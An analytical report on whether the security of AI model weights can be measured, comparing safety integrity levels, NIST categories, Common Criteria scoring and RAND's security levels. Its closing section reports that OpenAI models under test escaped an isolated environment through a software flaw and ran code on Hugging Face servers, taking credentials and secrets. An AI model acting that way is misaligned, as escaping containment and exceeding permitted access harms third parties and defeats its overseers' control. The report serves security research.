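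A list of paths has its own weakness, which is that it doesn't show how many are left. Two independent teams can give a rough idea, by the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose that one team finds 12 paths, another finds 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 12, so it probably finds about 5 in 12 of all paths, which puts the total at

12 × 10 ÷ 5 = 24

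Together, the teams found 17 different paths, so about seven remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all paths are equally easy to find, and the hardest ones are likely to be missing from both lists. If the two lists hardly overlapped, the developer would know that many more paths remained to be found.

Finding attack paths also helps only if someone closes them. In 2015 the TSA set up a process for correcting weaknesses that affected the whole screening system. Its inspectors submitted nine weaknesses they had found through covert tests. GAO found that by September 2018 the TSA had formally resolved none of them, and that in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

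## Levels defined as bands of a measured quantity

A developer that has closed the attack paths its testers found still has to tell outsiders how well it protects its weights. A few tests can't support an exact figure, but the developer could report a range. Levels are therefore sound if each one is a band on a stated scale, which is a middle position between levels and probabilities. The minutes in a safe's rating and RAND's 20-point bands for attack methods meet this condition, but RAND's security levels don't, because their definitions use "likely" without giving it a number.

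### Failure probabilities for safety equipment

Engineers in chemical plants and similar facilities use safety integrity levels (SILs), which come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. For example, a system might close a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each such rise in pressure is called a "demand", and the system's level depends on the average probability that it fails to respond to a demand. The bands below come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024).

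| Level | Average chance of failure on demand | Risk reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Olivier Iddir, an engineer who specialises in quantifying risk, calls the levels "order of magnitude bands of risk reduction". Because the bands are numerical, engineers can use them in calculations, which they couldn't do with ordinal ranks. For example, if the pressure gets too high once in ten years and the valve system is SIL 2, the tank should burst between once in 1,000 years and once in 10,000 years.

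For hardware, engineers can calculate the figure from failure rates. A simplified formula for a system without a backup is

average chance of failure on demand ≈ dangerous failures per hour × hours between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a part that breaks between tests stays broken for half the interval on average. Suppose the valve system has two dangerous failures per million hours and staff test it once a year (every 8,760 hours). Its chance of failure is 0.88%, which is in the SIL 2 band. If they test it every two years, the chance is 1.75% and the same equipment is only SIL 1. If automatic diagnostics immediately reveal nine out of ten failures, yearly testing gives 0.09%, which is in the SIL 3 band. For systems that have to act very often or continuously, engineers add up the hourly failure rates of all components and compare the total with a limit, according to Schneider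 Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*.

ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure* describes the evidence needed for a level as "far more than a quantitative exercise". Besides meeting the figure, engineers have to show that the system's architecture is suitable, which can mean backup components, and that each component has enough "systematic capability". PR electronics' *SIL Part 3* quotes the standard's definition of systematic capability as a measure of confidence, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4. The measure concerns systematic faults, which mostly result from human failure in design, operation or maintenance.

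The standard treats these faults separately because programming mistakes have no stable failure rate for engineers to measure. Valves wear out at a rate that a manufacturer can observe across thousands of copies. But if a programmer enters the wrong pressure limit, every copy of the controller fails whenever the pressure passes the correct limit. Once someone corrects the mistake, the record of past failures no longer applies. For such mistakes, the standard relies on requirements for the process, such as quality control, verification and validation.

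Safety integrity levels are a weaker precedent for numerical security levels than they first appear. The standard assigns a probability to hardware failures such as worn-out valves, but not to systematic faults such as programmers' mistakes. Thieves of model weights mostly exploit systematic faults, including software bugs, forgotten accounts and careless procedures. They also look for the weakest point in a system, while the pressure in a pipe acts on valves regardless of their strength.

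### Categories set by reference attacks

Cryptographers have to deal with intelligent attackers too. When NIST asked them for encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers, it defined five categories of strength. A scheme belongs to a category if breaking it takes at least as much computation as that category's reference attack. Some of these attacks search for the key of AES, a standard cipher, and others search for a collision, which is a pair of files for which a hash function computes the same short fingerprint. The table gives the estimates of the computation each attack takes from NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, counted in gates, or elementary operations.

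| Category | Reference attack | Ordinary gates | Quantum gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find an AES-128 key | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹⁷⁰ ÷ MAXDEPTH |
| 2 | Find a SHA3-256 collision | 2¹⁴⁶ | No separate estimate |
| 3 | Find an AES-192 key | 2²⁰⁷ | 2²³³ ÷ MAXDEPTH |
| 4 | Find a SHA3-384 collision | 2²¹⁰ | No separate estimate |
| 5 | Find an AES-256 key | 2²⁷² | 2²⁹⁸ ÷ MAXDEPTH |

MAXDEPTH is the number of gates that a quantum computer can perform one after another. NIST suggests values from 2⁴⁰, which the designs envisaged at the time would take about a year to perform, up to 2⁹⁶. Finding an AES-128 key takes 2¹³⁰ quantum gates if MAXDEPTH is 2⁴⁰, but 2¹⁰⁶, about 17 million times fewer, if it is 2⁶⁴.

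NIST chose broad categories over exact bits of security because nobody could predict which quantum algorithms researchers would discover or how fast and expensive quantum computers would be. The categories are unevenly spaced. An attack on category 2 takes eight times as many classical gates as an attack on category 1, while an attack on category 3 takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ times as many as an attack on category 2. RAND's five levels don't include a measure of how far apart they are.

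A gate count can also be converted into a rough dollar cost. In *Update on category 1 security*, Perlner (2020) estimated for NIST that 2¹⁴³ operations would cost about 2⁶⁴ (18 quintillion) dollars, mostly for energy. Solar panels covering the Earth would take around 500 years to collect that much energy.

Even so, NIST and its critics disagreed about whether Kyber-512, the smallest version of an encryption scheme that NIST had selected, met category 1. In 2022, researchers published an attack on it that they estimated would take 2¹³⁷ gates, 64 times fewer than the threshold. In *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, Moody (2022) announced that NIST still planned to include Kyber-512, because the best attacks need huge amounts of memory and a gate count doesn't account for memory use. He recommended the category 3 version as the default.

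Perlner defended the decision in Moody's discussion thread. Kyber-512 needed only six more bits to reach the threshold, and two other design teams' estimates implied that memory would add 20 to 40. Other uncertainties might make the attack easier by up to 16 bits. Taking the worst figure for both gives 137 + 20 − 16 = 141 bits, just below the threshold, but Perlner thought it unlikely that so many things would go wrong at once.

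The cryptographer Bernstein (2023) wrote in *NIST's criteria for attack-cost metrics* that NIST appeared to have replaced the gate count with "realistic models of computation". He had complained in Perlner's thread three years earlier that NIST still had no clear and stable definitions of its measures. He has a point, since a threshold is less useful if the body that set it can change the unit after seeing the result. But the numerical definition did narrow the argument, because both sides knew that the gap was about six bits and that the cost of memory would decide whether Kyber-512 closed it.

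### Points for an attacker's effort

Common Criteria laboratories, which certify security products, grade attacks by adding up points for five factors, as set out in the evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022). The last two columns of the table show the scoring for a hypothetical attack on a security chip that holds the key to a developer's encrypted weights.

| Factor | Range of points | Invented attack | Points |
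|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Two months | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | Documents shared under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (at least a month of access, or 100 samples) | Less than a day of access, fewer than ten chips | 1 |
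| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom-built equipment) | Specialised equipment | 4 |
| Total | | | 21 |

The manual divides the totals into bands: Basic (0–9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). The attack scores 21 points, so it requires High potential. If the attack works, the maker can't claim that the chip resists attackers with High potential, but can still claim that it resists those with Moderate potential if no easier attack succeeds.

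Adding the points is legitimate if they all measure one quantity in one unit, but they don't consistently measure either money or its logarithm. If they measured money, the points for expertise would depend on how long the work takes, because pay is multiplied by time. Yet using an expert instead of a layman adds six points whether the work takes a day or six months, although six months of an expert's time costs more than a hundred times as much as a day. Elapsed time roughly fits a money scale, since each extra month between the first and the fourth adds three points. If the points were logarithms, like bits of security, adding them would correspond to multiplying costs, and every doubling of the time should add the same number of points. But going from one month to two adds three points, and going from two to four adds six.

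The points therefore fit neither interpretation, and the manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven". It also notes that attackers can substitute one factor for another, such as expertise for time. The sum can still be a useful convention, as exam marks are, if different laboratories give the same attack similar totals and attacks with higher totals are harder to carry out.

The manual's worked example gives some reason to doubt that the first of these conditions holds. A layman guesses a four-digit number at a terminal, which takes 42 hours on average, and the manual gives the attack 1 point. But its table assigns one point for the time and another for "easy" access, for a total of 2. Since "easy" means less than a day of access, 42 hours at the terminal could count as "moderate", which would bring the total to 5. All three totals are in the lowest band, so the rating is the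 same. But the Enhanced-Basic band is only four points wide, and a similar disagreement there could change the rating.

The top band, "Beyond High", is the main problem for theft by states. The highest possible total is 57, so this band covers more than half of the scale, and most operations by an intelligence agency would probably fall into it. Laboratories also rate attacks one at a time, although the manual warns that one flaw can make another easier to exploit. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, lists "multi-part attacks" as not really considered, and stealing weights from a network normally involves many parts.

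Smartcard evaluators divide the effort of an attack into identification (working out the attack) and exploitation (repeating it). In GlobalPlatform's comparison, elapsed time can earn up to 19 points in the general scheme, but up to 6 for identification and 10 for exploitation in the smartcard scheme. The division is useful because a state that reuses an exploit spends mostly exploitation effort. However, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds the points for both phases into one sum, so the total doesn't show how much effort each phase takes.

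### An AI security level as a band

RAND's levels have more in common with NIST's categories than with safety integrity levels. IEC 61508 specifies an event and divides the probability of failure into bands. RAND divides attackers into bands but leaves the tolerated probability blank. Filling in the blank for SL4 might give:

*There is at most a 10% chance that one OC4 operation obtains the weights within a year, judged with 80% confidence.*

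Every term in this definition requires evidence, and only some of it exists.

| Term | Evidence required | Available so far |
|---|---|---|
| One OC4 operation | Test attackers equivalent to 100 people with $10 million and a state's tools | RAND's definition, and military red teams that fall short of advanced attackers |
| Obtains the weights | A rule on whether partial or compressed copies count | The size of the file, but no common rule |
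| Within a year | Proof that the protection lasts as software and staff change | Tests of single controls, which the next update can make obsolete |
| At most a 10% chance | Many independent attacks, or a model with reliable inputs | Expert estimates, and success rates for other targets |
| 80% confidence | A statistical bound, or experts with a good record on similar questions | Calibration training, but no record of thefts to check forecasts against |

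If the confidence is statistical, 16 independent operations would all have to fail, because 0.9¹⁶ is just under 20%. At $10 million each, they would cost $160 million. If one of them succeeded, the developer would need 29 operations in total, costing $290 million.

If the confidence is an expert's degree of belief, the definition allows the overall chance of theft to exceed the stated limit. An expert might be 80% sure that the chance of theft is at most 10%, but fear that theft is certain otherwise. The overall chance could then be as high as 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%. A regulator who wanted to keep the overall chance below 10% would have to set that limit explicitly.

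### Exact wording without a test

A sceptic could reply that a numerical definition without a test is only more exact wording. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, gives a working definition of assurance as an estimate of how likely a system is to fail in a particular way. By that standard, a developer that adopts the 10% definition but cannot estimate the chance well provides no more assurance than before. The 10% figure may even mislead readers into assuming that someone has measured it.

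No developer could convincingly show today that it meets the definition, as the sceptic says, but exact wording makes a claim much easier to refute. Suppose a developer pays for three independent OC4 operations and two of them obtain the weights. If each operation's true chance of success were 10%, a result at least this bad would occur less than 3% of the time, so the developer would have to withdraw its claim. RAND's current wording for SL4 can be read as allowing 52% of operations to succeed, which would make a result at least this bad more likely than not.

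The developer could also follow IEC 61508 and use numbers only for the parts of its protection that it can test repeatedly. For example, it could run drills in which someone starts copying a dummy file and the security staff have to cut the connection in time. Sixteen successes in a row would show, with 80% confidence, that they succeed at least 90% of the time, provided the drills were independent and realistic. For undiscovered software flaws and disloyal employees, the developer would need rules about code review, vetting and access instead of probabilities.

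## Whether security can be measured at all

Rules about code review, vetting and access would cover the parts of a developer's protection that the developer can't test repeatedly. Some researchers think those parts determine whether a system is breached, so any number for the whole system is guesswork. If they are right, this applies to estimates of probability, cost and time, however carefully someone calculates them.

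### Methods without validation

Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed a significant part of the research from 1981 to 2008 that tried to express security in numbers. He classified this work by its perspective on security, what it quantified, what it assumed, and how it had been validated, if at all. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from computer science, economics and reliability theory, but had rarely compared the results with data or with each other's methods.

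Verendel used "weak hypothesis" to mean that the evidence was missing, not that anyone had shown security to be unmeasurable. He also objected that many assumptions came from other fields and had little support in working computer systems. Later data supported his objection to one of these assumptions, the exponential distribution, which fitted the times between real intrusions poorly. Six years after Verendel's paper, Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes (2015) were still studying the lack of validation in *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification Methods*.

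Shostack + Friends Blog's *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* replies that Verendel tested too broad a claim. It points out that nobody can correctly represent "health" in numbers either, but many aspects of health are usefully measurable. This is fair, and a developer can likewise measure aspects of its security, such as how quickly its staff cut off a suspicious connection. But doctors can turn a patient's blood pressure into a risk of heart attack only because researchers followed thousands of people for years and recorded who fell ill. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI developers, so a developer can't turn its response time into a probability of theft.

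### One flaw is enough

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wanted a rating for software like the one for safes, but in 2006 he reluctantly concluded that software was too brittle for one. Any program can contain a mistake, including those that provide security, so a single well-aimed attack can defeat any one defence.

Adding layers helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can defeat them one at a time. Suppose each of three layers has a secret code with 1,000 possibilities. If the attacker learns that each code is right before starting on the next, all three take at most 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 guesses. If all three codes had to be right at once, they would take up to 1,000³, or a billion. Ciphers get their strength from this kind of multiplication, but in layered software the effort of breaking each layer is only added together, and an attacker who buys a copy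 of the product can practise on each layer in private. Bellovin thought each layer's strength was close to zero, and therefore that their combined strength was also close to zero.

This poses a difficulty for RAND's benchmarks, which require two independent layers of security at SL3 and eight at SL5. If every layer took the same effort to defeat, SL5 would cost an attacker four times as much as SL3. But the ceiling on the attacker's budget rises a thousandfold, from $1 million to $1 billion. Each layer at SL5 would have to be far harder to defeat, or the layers would have to protect in some way other than adding to the attacker's effort.

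The layers could detect the intruder. If each layer has an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm in time, the chances of going unnoticed multiply, so an attacker gets past two layers unnoticed 64% of the time but past eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Bellovin considered a similar idea, in which each layer detects and repairs a break so that the attacker has to start again, but in 2006 research on it was at a very early stage. Layered detection also fails if the alarms share a weakness.

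Bellovin denied only that people could measure a program's strength. He accepted that they could estimate the probability that it contains a flaw, for instance from the effort spent on auditing it. A probability curve can then represent brittleness, as with the network that had a 10% chance of containing a fatal, easily exploited mistake. Someone still has to justify the 10%, and an audit that finds no mistake isn't enough on its own.

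Mathematical proof doesn't remove the difficulty. Researchers proved that a variant of SSH, a common protocol for logging in to remote computers, was secure, but others then attacked it successfully. The proof had left out differences in how real programs report errors, and those differences revealed small pieces of the encrypted data. Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans argue in *Measuring Security* that any metric reduces a complex system to a number, and so depends on assumptions and abstractions. An attacker can look for places where those assumptions are false.

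### What a break proves

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the premise that no observation can show that a system is secure, because the next attack might succeed. A claim that a system is insecure therefore can't be proved wrong, although a successful attack can disprove a claim that it is secure. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but anyone who thinks such a password will be guessed can still say that it hasn't happened yet.

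The same reasoning applies to necessary measures. To refute "a system needs X to be secure", someone would have to point to a secure system without X, and nobody can identify one. Evidence can therefore add measures to a list but never remove them. Herley gives the example of using a different password for every account. This is sufficient to stop a break-in at one company from exposing a customer's other accounts. If people treat it as necessary, someone with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits has to memorise 4,525 bits, as much as the first 1,362 places of π. (The passwords take 4,000 bits, and remembering which one belongs to which account takes the other 525.)

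RAND's benchmarks face this problem because they are lists of minimum measures. If a developer omitted one of the 262 controls for SL3 and had nothing stolen for ten years, that wouldn't show the control was unnecessary, since the developer may have been lucky. A theft from a developer with all 262 would at least be evidence that they aren't enough, although the standard's wording, "likely thwart", allows for some thefts.

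The bare claim that a measure "improves" security is hard to refute. If companies with and without the measure fare equally well, its supporters can offer several explanations. The measure may be a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk. Attackers may currently have an easier route. Or attacks may be so rare that a difference would show only among millions of users. Any of these could be true, so Herley recommends stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. A developer might predict that staff will interrupt a red team copying a dummy weight file more often at sites with a data cap than at sites without one. Equal interruption rates over enough trials would then count against the cap.

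Herley's argument supports the use of numbers in two ways, although it is sometimes taken as a reason to give up on them. First, his result about predictions applies only to those without a time limit. "Someone will steal the weights" can never be proved wrong unless it has a deadline, such as "within two years". P(b, t) includes a time limit by definition. A single outcome still can't refute a probability, since a theft is compatible with a 5% risk, but a long series of outcomes can. Second, Herley answers the complaint that nobody knows the probability of most attacks. Without such estimates, people choose between security measures by judging which assumptions sound plausible, which is no less subjective. He considers probabilistic methods very useful in practice if they assume realistic limits on what attackers know and on their ability to switch attacks for free.

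### Three decades of untested advice

In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot asked why security research so seldom corrects its mistakes. Their clearest example is passwords. In the late 1970s, experts recommended adding capitals, digits and special characters, assuming people would then choose nearly random strings. This became a standard requirement, but for about three decades hardly anyone checked whether it worked, partly because systems stored passwords in a scrambled form that made them hard to study.

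When researchers did check the assumption, it proved false, as did other beliefs about passwords. In one experiment, many new passwords chosen after a forced change were easy to guess from the old ones. In another, a common score for password strength correlated poorly with resistance to guessing.

Both sceptics and those who think security can be measured can cite this history. People trusted a plausible but wrong number for years because nobody compared it with real guessing attacks. But researchers exposed the error by measurement, and an analysis of passwords from 70 million Yahoo! users even led to better measures of how hard passwords are to guess. So at least this part of security could be measured once someone had the data.

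Other parts of security are harder to measure. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2010 that nobody can definitively measure a level of security, since a metric can't reflect kinds of attack nobody has yet observed. Some people also argue that security is unlike other sciences because attackers think and adapt. Herley and van Oorschot don't accept this as a reason to exempt security from testing, since biologists also study pathogens that evolve, and astronomers can't run experiments on stars either. But they also warn against requiring quantitative metrics where no meaningful ones exist.

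Flater, in slides for a NIST workshop on software metrics, says the difficulty is prediction, not measurement. Calling one program five times as vulnerable as another is usually nonsense, because vulnerability has no unit. But it is meaningful to say that one developer is five times as likely as another to lose its weights to a million-dollar operation within a year. That statement is a forecast, and only outcomes can show whether it was a good one. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly proposes that security claims in general should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This requires a developer to state its claim precisely enough for a counterexample to be possible.

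### Why better-defended firms can report more incidents

Even where data on outcomes exist, they are easy to misread. In *SoK*, a 2021 review of cyber risk studies, Woods and Böhme found that researchers disagree about whether data breaches are becoming more frequent. They also concluded that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses are exceptional in size, and that stock markets now react less severely to incidents than they used to. But they warned that studying harm alone leads to fatalism, because it doesn't show what would reduce the harm.

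It is much harder to show that a defence works, since simple correlations can suggest the opposite. In some studies, companies that spend more on security or install more updates appear to suffer more compromises. An invented population of 200 firms shows how this can happen when attackers prefer prominent targets:

| | Well-defended firms | Poorly defended firms |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent, 10 attacks a year each | 80 | 20 |
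| Obscure, 1 attack a year each | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 5% |
| Expected incidents per year | 16.4 | 14 |

An attack on a well-defended firm is less than half as likely to succeed, yet the well-defended group has more incidents because most of its firms are prominent and so are attacked more often. If well-defended firms notice 90% of their incidents and the other firms notice 50%, the reported figures are about 14.8 for the well-defended group and 7 for the other, and an analyst who looked only at the reports would conclude that good security doubles the risk.

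Comparing firms of similar prominence corrects the error. Among prominent firms, the well-defended ones expect 0.2 incidents a year each and the poorly defended ones 0.5. To correct for this generally, Woods and Böhme use a causal model that treats security as a latent factor, which nobody observes directly but researchers can infer from several indicators, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. In studies that account for the threat a company faces and how exposed it is, security does help explain which companies are compromised, especially when the studies use several indicators of security.

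This is probably the best evidence against the view that security can't be measured at all. It also shows that measurement requires many organisations, several indicators for each, and data on who was attacked. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they differ in prominence as well as in defences. If one reported more intrusions than its rivals, it might be the least secure, the most attacked or the best at detecting them.

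### Attackers who watch and adapt

The deeper dispute is whether an attack has a probability at all when the attacker watches the defences and responds to them. Terrorism analysts argued about this at length. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security estimated the risk of biological attacks with probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear engineering that multiplies the probabilities of successive events. Some of these events were the terrorists' own decisions. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the method, in part because terrorists choose their actions in response to the defences, so an analyst can't treat those choices like the failure of a pump.

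Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, went further and called such assessments of terrorism "unjustified in general". Terrorists can research several options before deciding, and decisions based on the analysts' probabilities don't hedge enough against this. Cox had also criticised risk matrices in 2008, but that paper took the probabilities as given. His two positions are therefore compatible, and his criticism of ordinal ratings can't be used to support numerical probabilities for intelligent attackers.

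Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities. They thought such a new field would probably need more than one method, and that probabilistic analysis could be one of them. They argued that intelligence analysts could take terrorists' knowledge into account when estimating the chance of an attack, because they constantly follow terrorists' activities, motives and capabilities. Ezell also complained that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that he had not addressed any of their technical points.

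A third group proposed calculating the attacker's choice instead of estimating it. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists several articles of this kind, including "The Elephant in the Room Is Called Game Theory" and a bioterrorism model with an intelligent adversary by Gregory Parnell and colleagues. In such models, the attacker picks the best available option and the defender plans for that.

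### When the attacker changes route

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose thieves can reach a developer's weights through the staff login system, where 20% of attempts succeed, or through a supplier's maintenance connection, where 12% succeed. In the past, 80% of attackers have tried the login system and 20% the supplier. The chance that an attack succeeds is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 12% = 18.4%

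The developer can afford improvements that reduce the two success rates by a total of 18 percentage points, split between them in any way. The table compares two splits.

| Improvement | Login | Supplier | If attackers keep their habits | If all choose the easier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12% | 18.4% | 20% |
| All 18 points on the login system | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| 13 points on login, 5 on the supplier | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

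An analyst who assumes that attackers will keep their habits recommends spending everything on the login system and predicts a risk of 4%. If the attackers notice the change and all move to the supplier's connection, the risk rises to 12%. The estimate was accurate at the time, but the decision based on it changed the attackers' behaviour. A game theorist would recommend making both routes equally hard to attack, which gives a risk of 7% whatever the attackers do.

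The game theorist's answer also assumes that every attacker will switch targets, but some won't notice the change or have the skills to use another route. If a share s of those who used to attack the login system switch to the supplier, the first plan leaves a risk of 4% + 8s%, which is below the second plan's 7% only if s is less than 0.375. In this example, the philosophical question about adaptive attackers therefore becomes an empirical one about whether more than three in eight of them would switch.

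Security levels have the same problem. A developer that countered all but one of the attack methods on RAND's list might still lose its weights to every attacker who found the gap. RAND responds cautiously by requiring developers to meet a whole list before claiming a level, which resembles the game theorist's plan more than the analyst's.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has studied a target can tell apart situations that look the same to the analyst. Brown and Cox's most technical argument is that the probabilities of this attacker's actions can then be mathematically unmeasurable from the analyst's point of view. These probabilities depend on facts the analyst doesn't have, so no single value is correct for every situation the analyst considers possible.

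Suppose a developer has ten systems, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a usable flaw. An attacker who picks a system at random succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who can scan all ten and choose a flawed one succeeds whenever at least one system has a flaw, which happens 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An analyst who used the average system's 10% would understate the risk from the second attacker by a factor of more than six.

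But the analyst could have calculated the 65% by assuming that the attacker would scan first, so an attacker's information advantage doesn't prevent the analyst from estimating the overall risk. It does prevent a useful estimate for each system, because each has the same 6.5% chance of being the one the attacker breaks into, and the developer can't tell from that figure which to repair. Brown and Cox seem to be right that a list of attack probabilities is a poor guide for distributing defences, but this doesn't show that a break-in has no overall probability.

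Part of the dispute also concerns the probability of an attack, which security levels don't require. Terrorism analysts had to estimate whether terrorists would attack, and with which weapon. P(b, t) is the probability that an operation succeeds, given that the attacker has decided to target a particular developer. The attacker can still choose a route, so a careful estimate has to assume the best route that an attacker of that class would find. A forecast of thefts per year, like the one in FAIR, includes the number of attempts, so it faces the same difficulty as the terrorism estimates.

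### Uncertainty instead of frequency

Those who want numbers have a more general answer to the sceptics. They say a probability can describe how uncertain someone is, given what that person knows, and need not be a frequency. A theft next year can have a probability in this sense even though next year happens only once. Similarly, a chess player can think that an opponent will probably castle, although the opponent is free not to. Two analysts with different information can therefore give different probabilities for the same theft without either being mistaken.

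Probabilities can be tested even when an opponent adapts. Chess ratings predict fairly well how often one player will beat another, even though each responds to the other's moves. Those predictions are possible because players leave long records of results. The main obstacle to testing probabilities of weight theft is the lack of such a record, which would remain a problem even if attackers didn't adapt.

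If a probability describes the analyst's uncertainty, a developer that reports a 4% risk is stating its analysts' judgment, given their information, rather than a property of the system. Such an estimate can be legitimate to state and still be inaccurate, so readers have to ask how good those analysts' other forecasts have been.

The quantifiers also reply that security levels depend on the same judgement. If nobody can estimate P, nobody can know that a system "can likely thwart" a criminal syndicate either, and leaving out the number doesn't reduce the uncertainty. A sceptic who accepts "SL3" but rejects "at most 20%" therefore needs another reason, such as a belief that readers trust numbers too much. The reply fails only against sceptics who would drop both levels and probabilities and report only which controls a developer has installed.

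Krisper points out that analysts can use statistical tests to find some errors in a quantitative model, such as factors that overlap or make no difference to the result. But these tests don't reveal a factor missing from the model, such as Bellovin's single undiscovered flaw, so the quantitative method's advantage is limited to errors where the sceptics' objection is weakest.

### Evidence that would settle it

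Some later work, such as EPSS, has been compared with data, as Verendel demanded. EPSS forecasts the behaviour of attackers who also adapt, which is further evidence that adaptation alone doesn't make forecasting impossible. The studies Woods and Böhme reviewed link security to compromise across many companies. Neither kind of work covers a determined attack on one well-defended target.

Data on security is scarce partly because companies don't like to reveal their defences or losses. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes a way around this. With cryptographic computing, a group of organisations can calculate combined figures on their security, incidents and losses without any of them disclosing its own data. AI developers could use the same technique to pool the results of test attacks and near misses. However, pooling wouldn't increase the number of actual thefts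 to learn from, and with so few participants, even a combined figure might reveal something about each of them.

To test whether its estimates remain accurate when attackers adapt, a developer could run the earlier example as an experiment. It would harden the login system on an accurate copy of its network, record its 4% forecast, and let independent attackers choose any route. If 4% were right, six or more of 60 attacks would succeed about 3% of the time. If every attacker moved to the supplier's connection and the true rate were 12%, that result would occur about 74% of the time. The developer could also estimate s by telling half the attackers about the improvement and leaving the rest to find out for themselves.

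If forecasts held up in such experiments across several developers and several rounds of hardening, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics. If they failed after each change, or did no better than a guess based on the average developer, the sceptics would have the better case, and developers should stop publishing such figures. A mixed result seems more likely, with good forecasts for common attack methods and poor ones for new methods. Whatever the result, the experiments would cover only attackers who are no more inventive than the testers.

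## Whether evidence from weaker attackers extends to states

SL4 and SL5 concern states, which are probably more inventive than any team an AI developer could hire. Most evidence about attacks comes from students, commercial testers, criminals and, more recently, AI models on simulated networks. Some of this evidence applies to states, because each of RAND's attacker classes has all the abilities of the classes below it. If a $10,000 operation can steal a developer's weights, a state can too. But a state may also succeed where that operation fails, using methods that the smaller attacker lacks.

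### Where the experts disagreed

When RAND's experts scored the 38 attack methods, their answers were similar for OC1 to OC3 but diverged for OC4 and OC5. Their opinions also varied little on ordinary digital attacks, such as cracking passwords or exploiting unpatched software, but widely on physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, human intelligence and access to isolated networks.

Hired testers can seldom try the methods in that second group. RAND scored eight of the 38 methods as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A test by a team with a criminal gang's abilities gives no direct evidence about those eight.

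Unequal knowledge may explain part of the disagreement. RAND found that even some senior security experts didn't know of certain state tools or assumed they couldn't work. Six of the 32 people it interviewed were national security officials. If those six put a method's chance of success at 80% and the other 26 put it at 20%, the average would be 31%, even if only the officials had seen the method used. RAND disregarded claims that something was infeasible when known attacks contradicted them, but it couldn't do so when the contradicting attacks were still secret. The officials could also overestimate a method's chance of success if they hear more about operations that worked than about those that failed.

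Detected attacks understate what states can do, because the most skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. Suppose that criminals steal two models and states steal five. If 80% of the criminal thefts become public but only 10% of the state thefts do, the public record will contain, on average, 1.6 criminal thefts and 0.5 state thefts. An analyst who relied on that record would think that criminals had stolen about three times as many models as states, although states had actually stolen more than twice as many as criminals.

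### Known leaks and intrusions

RAND cites two leaked models, Meta's LLaMA and one from Mistral. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers before someone posted them online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. This is presumably why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still recorded no confirmed theft.

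Outsiders have also reached other assets of AI companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary that relies on press reports, lists an intrusion at OpenAI and several lapses at Anthropic. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* and International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) describe how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

| Date | Incident | What got out |
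|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Someone posts Meta's LLaMA online | Weights |
| 2023 | A hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging system | Private information about its technology |
| January 2024 | A Mistral model appears online | Weights |
| March 2026 | Anthropic exposes the code of its Claude Code application by mistake | Source code |
| April 2026 | An unauthorised group reaches Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access | Access to the model, but no known copy of the weights |
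| July 2026 | OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Datasets, credentials and hundreds of stored secrets |

As far as is publicly known, no state was behind any of these incidents. The July attack is still relevant to isolation, a defence that developers want to use against states. OpenAI had put the models in what it called a "highly isolated environment", connected to the outside only through software for installing packages. According to ITPro, the models found an unknown flaw in that software and used it to reach the internet. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. A network with no external connection would not have had that particular weakness.

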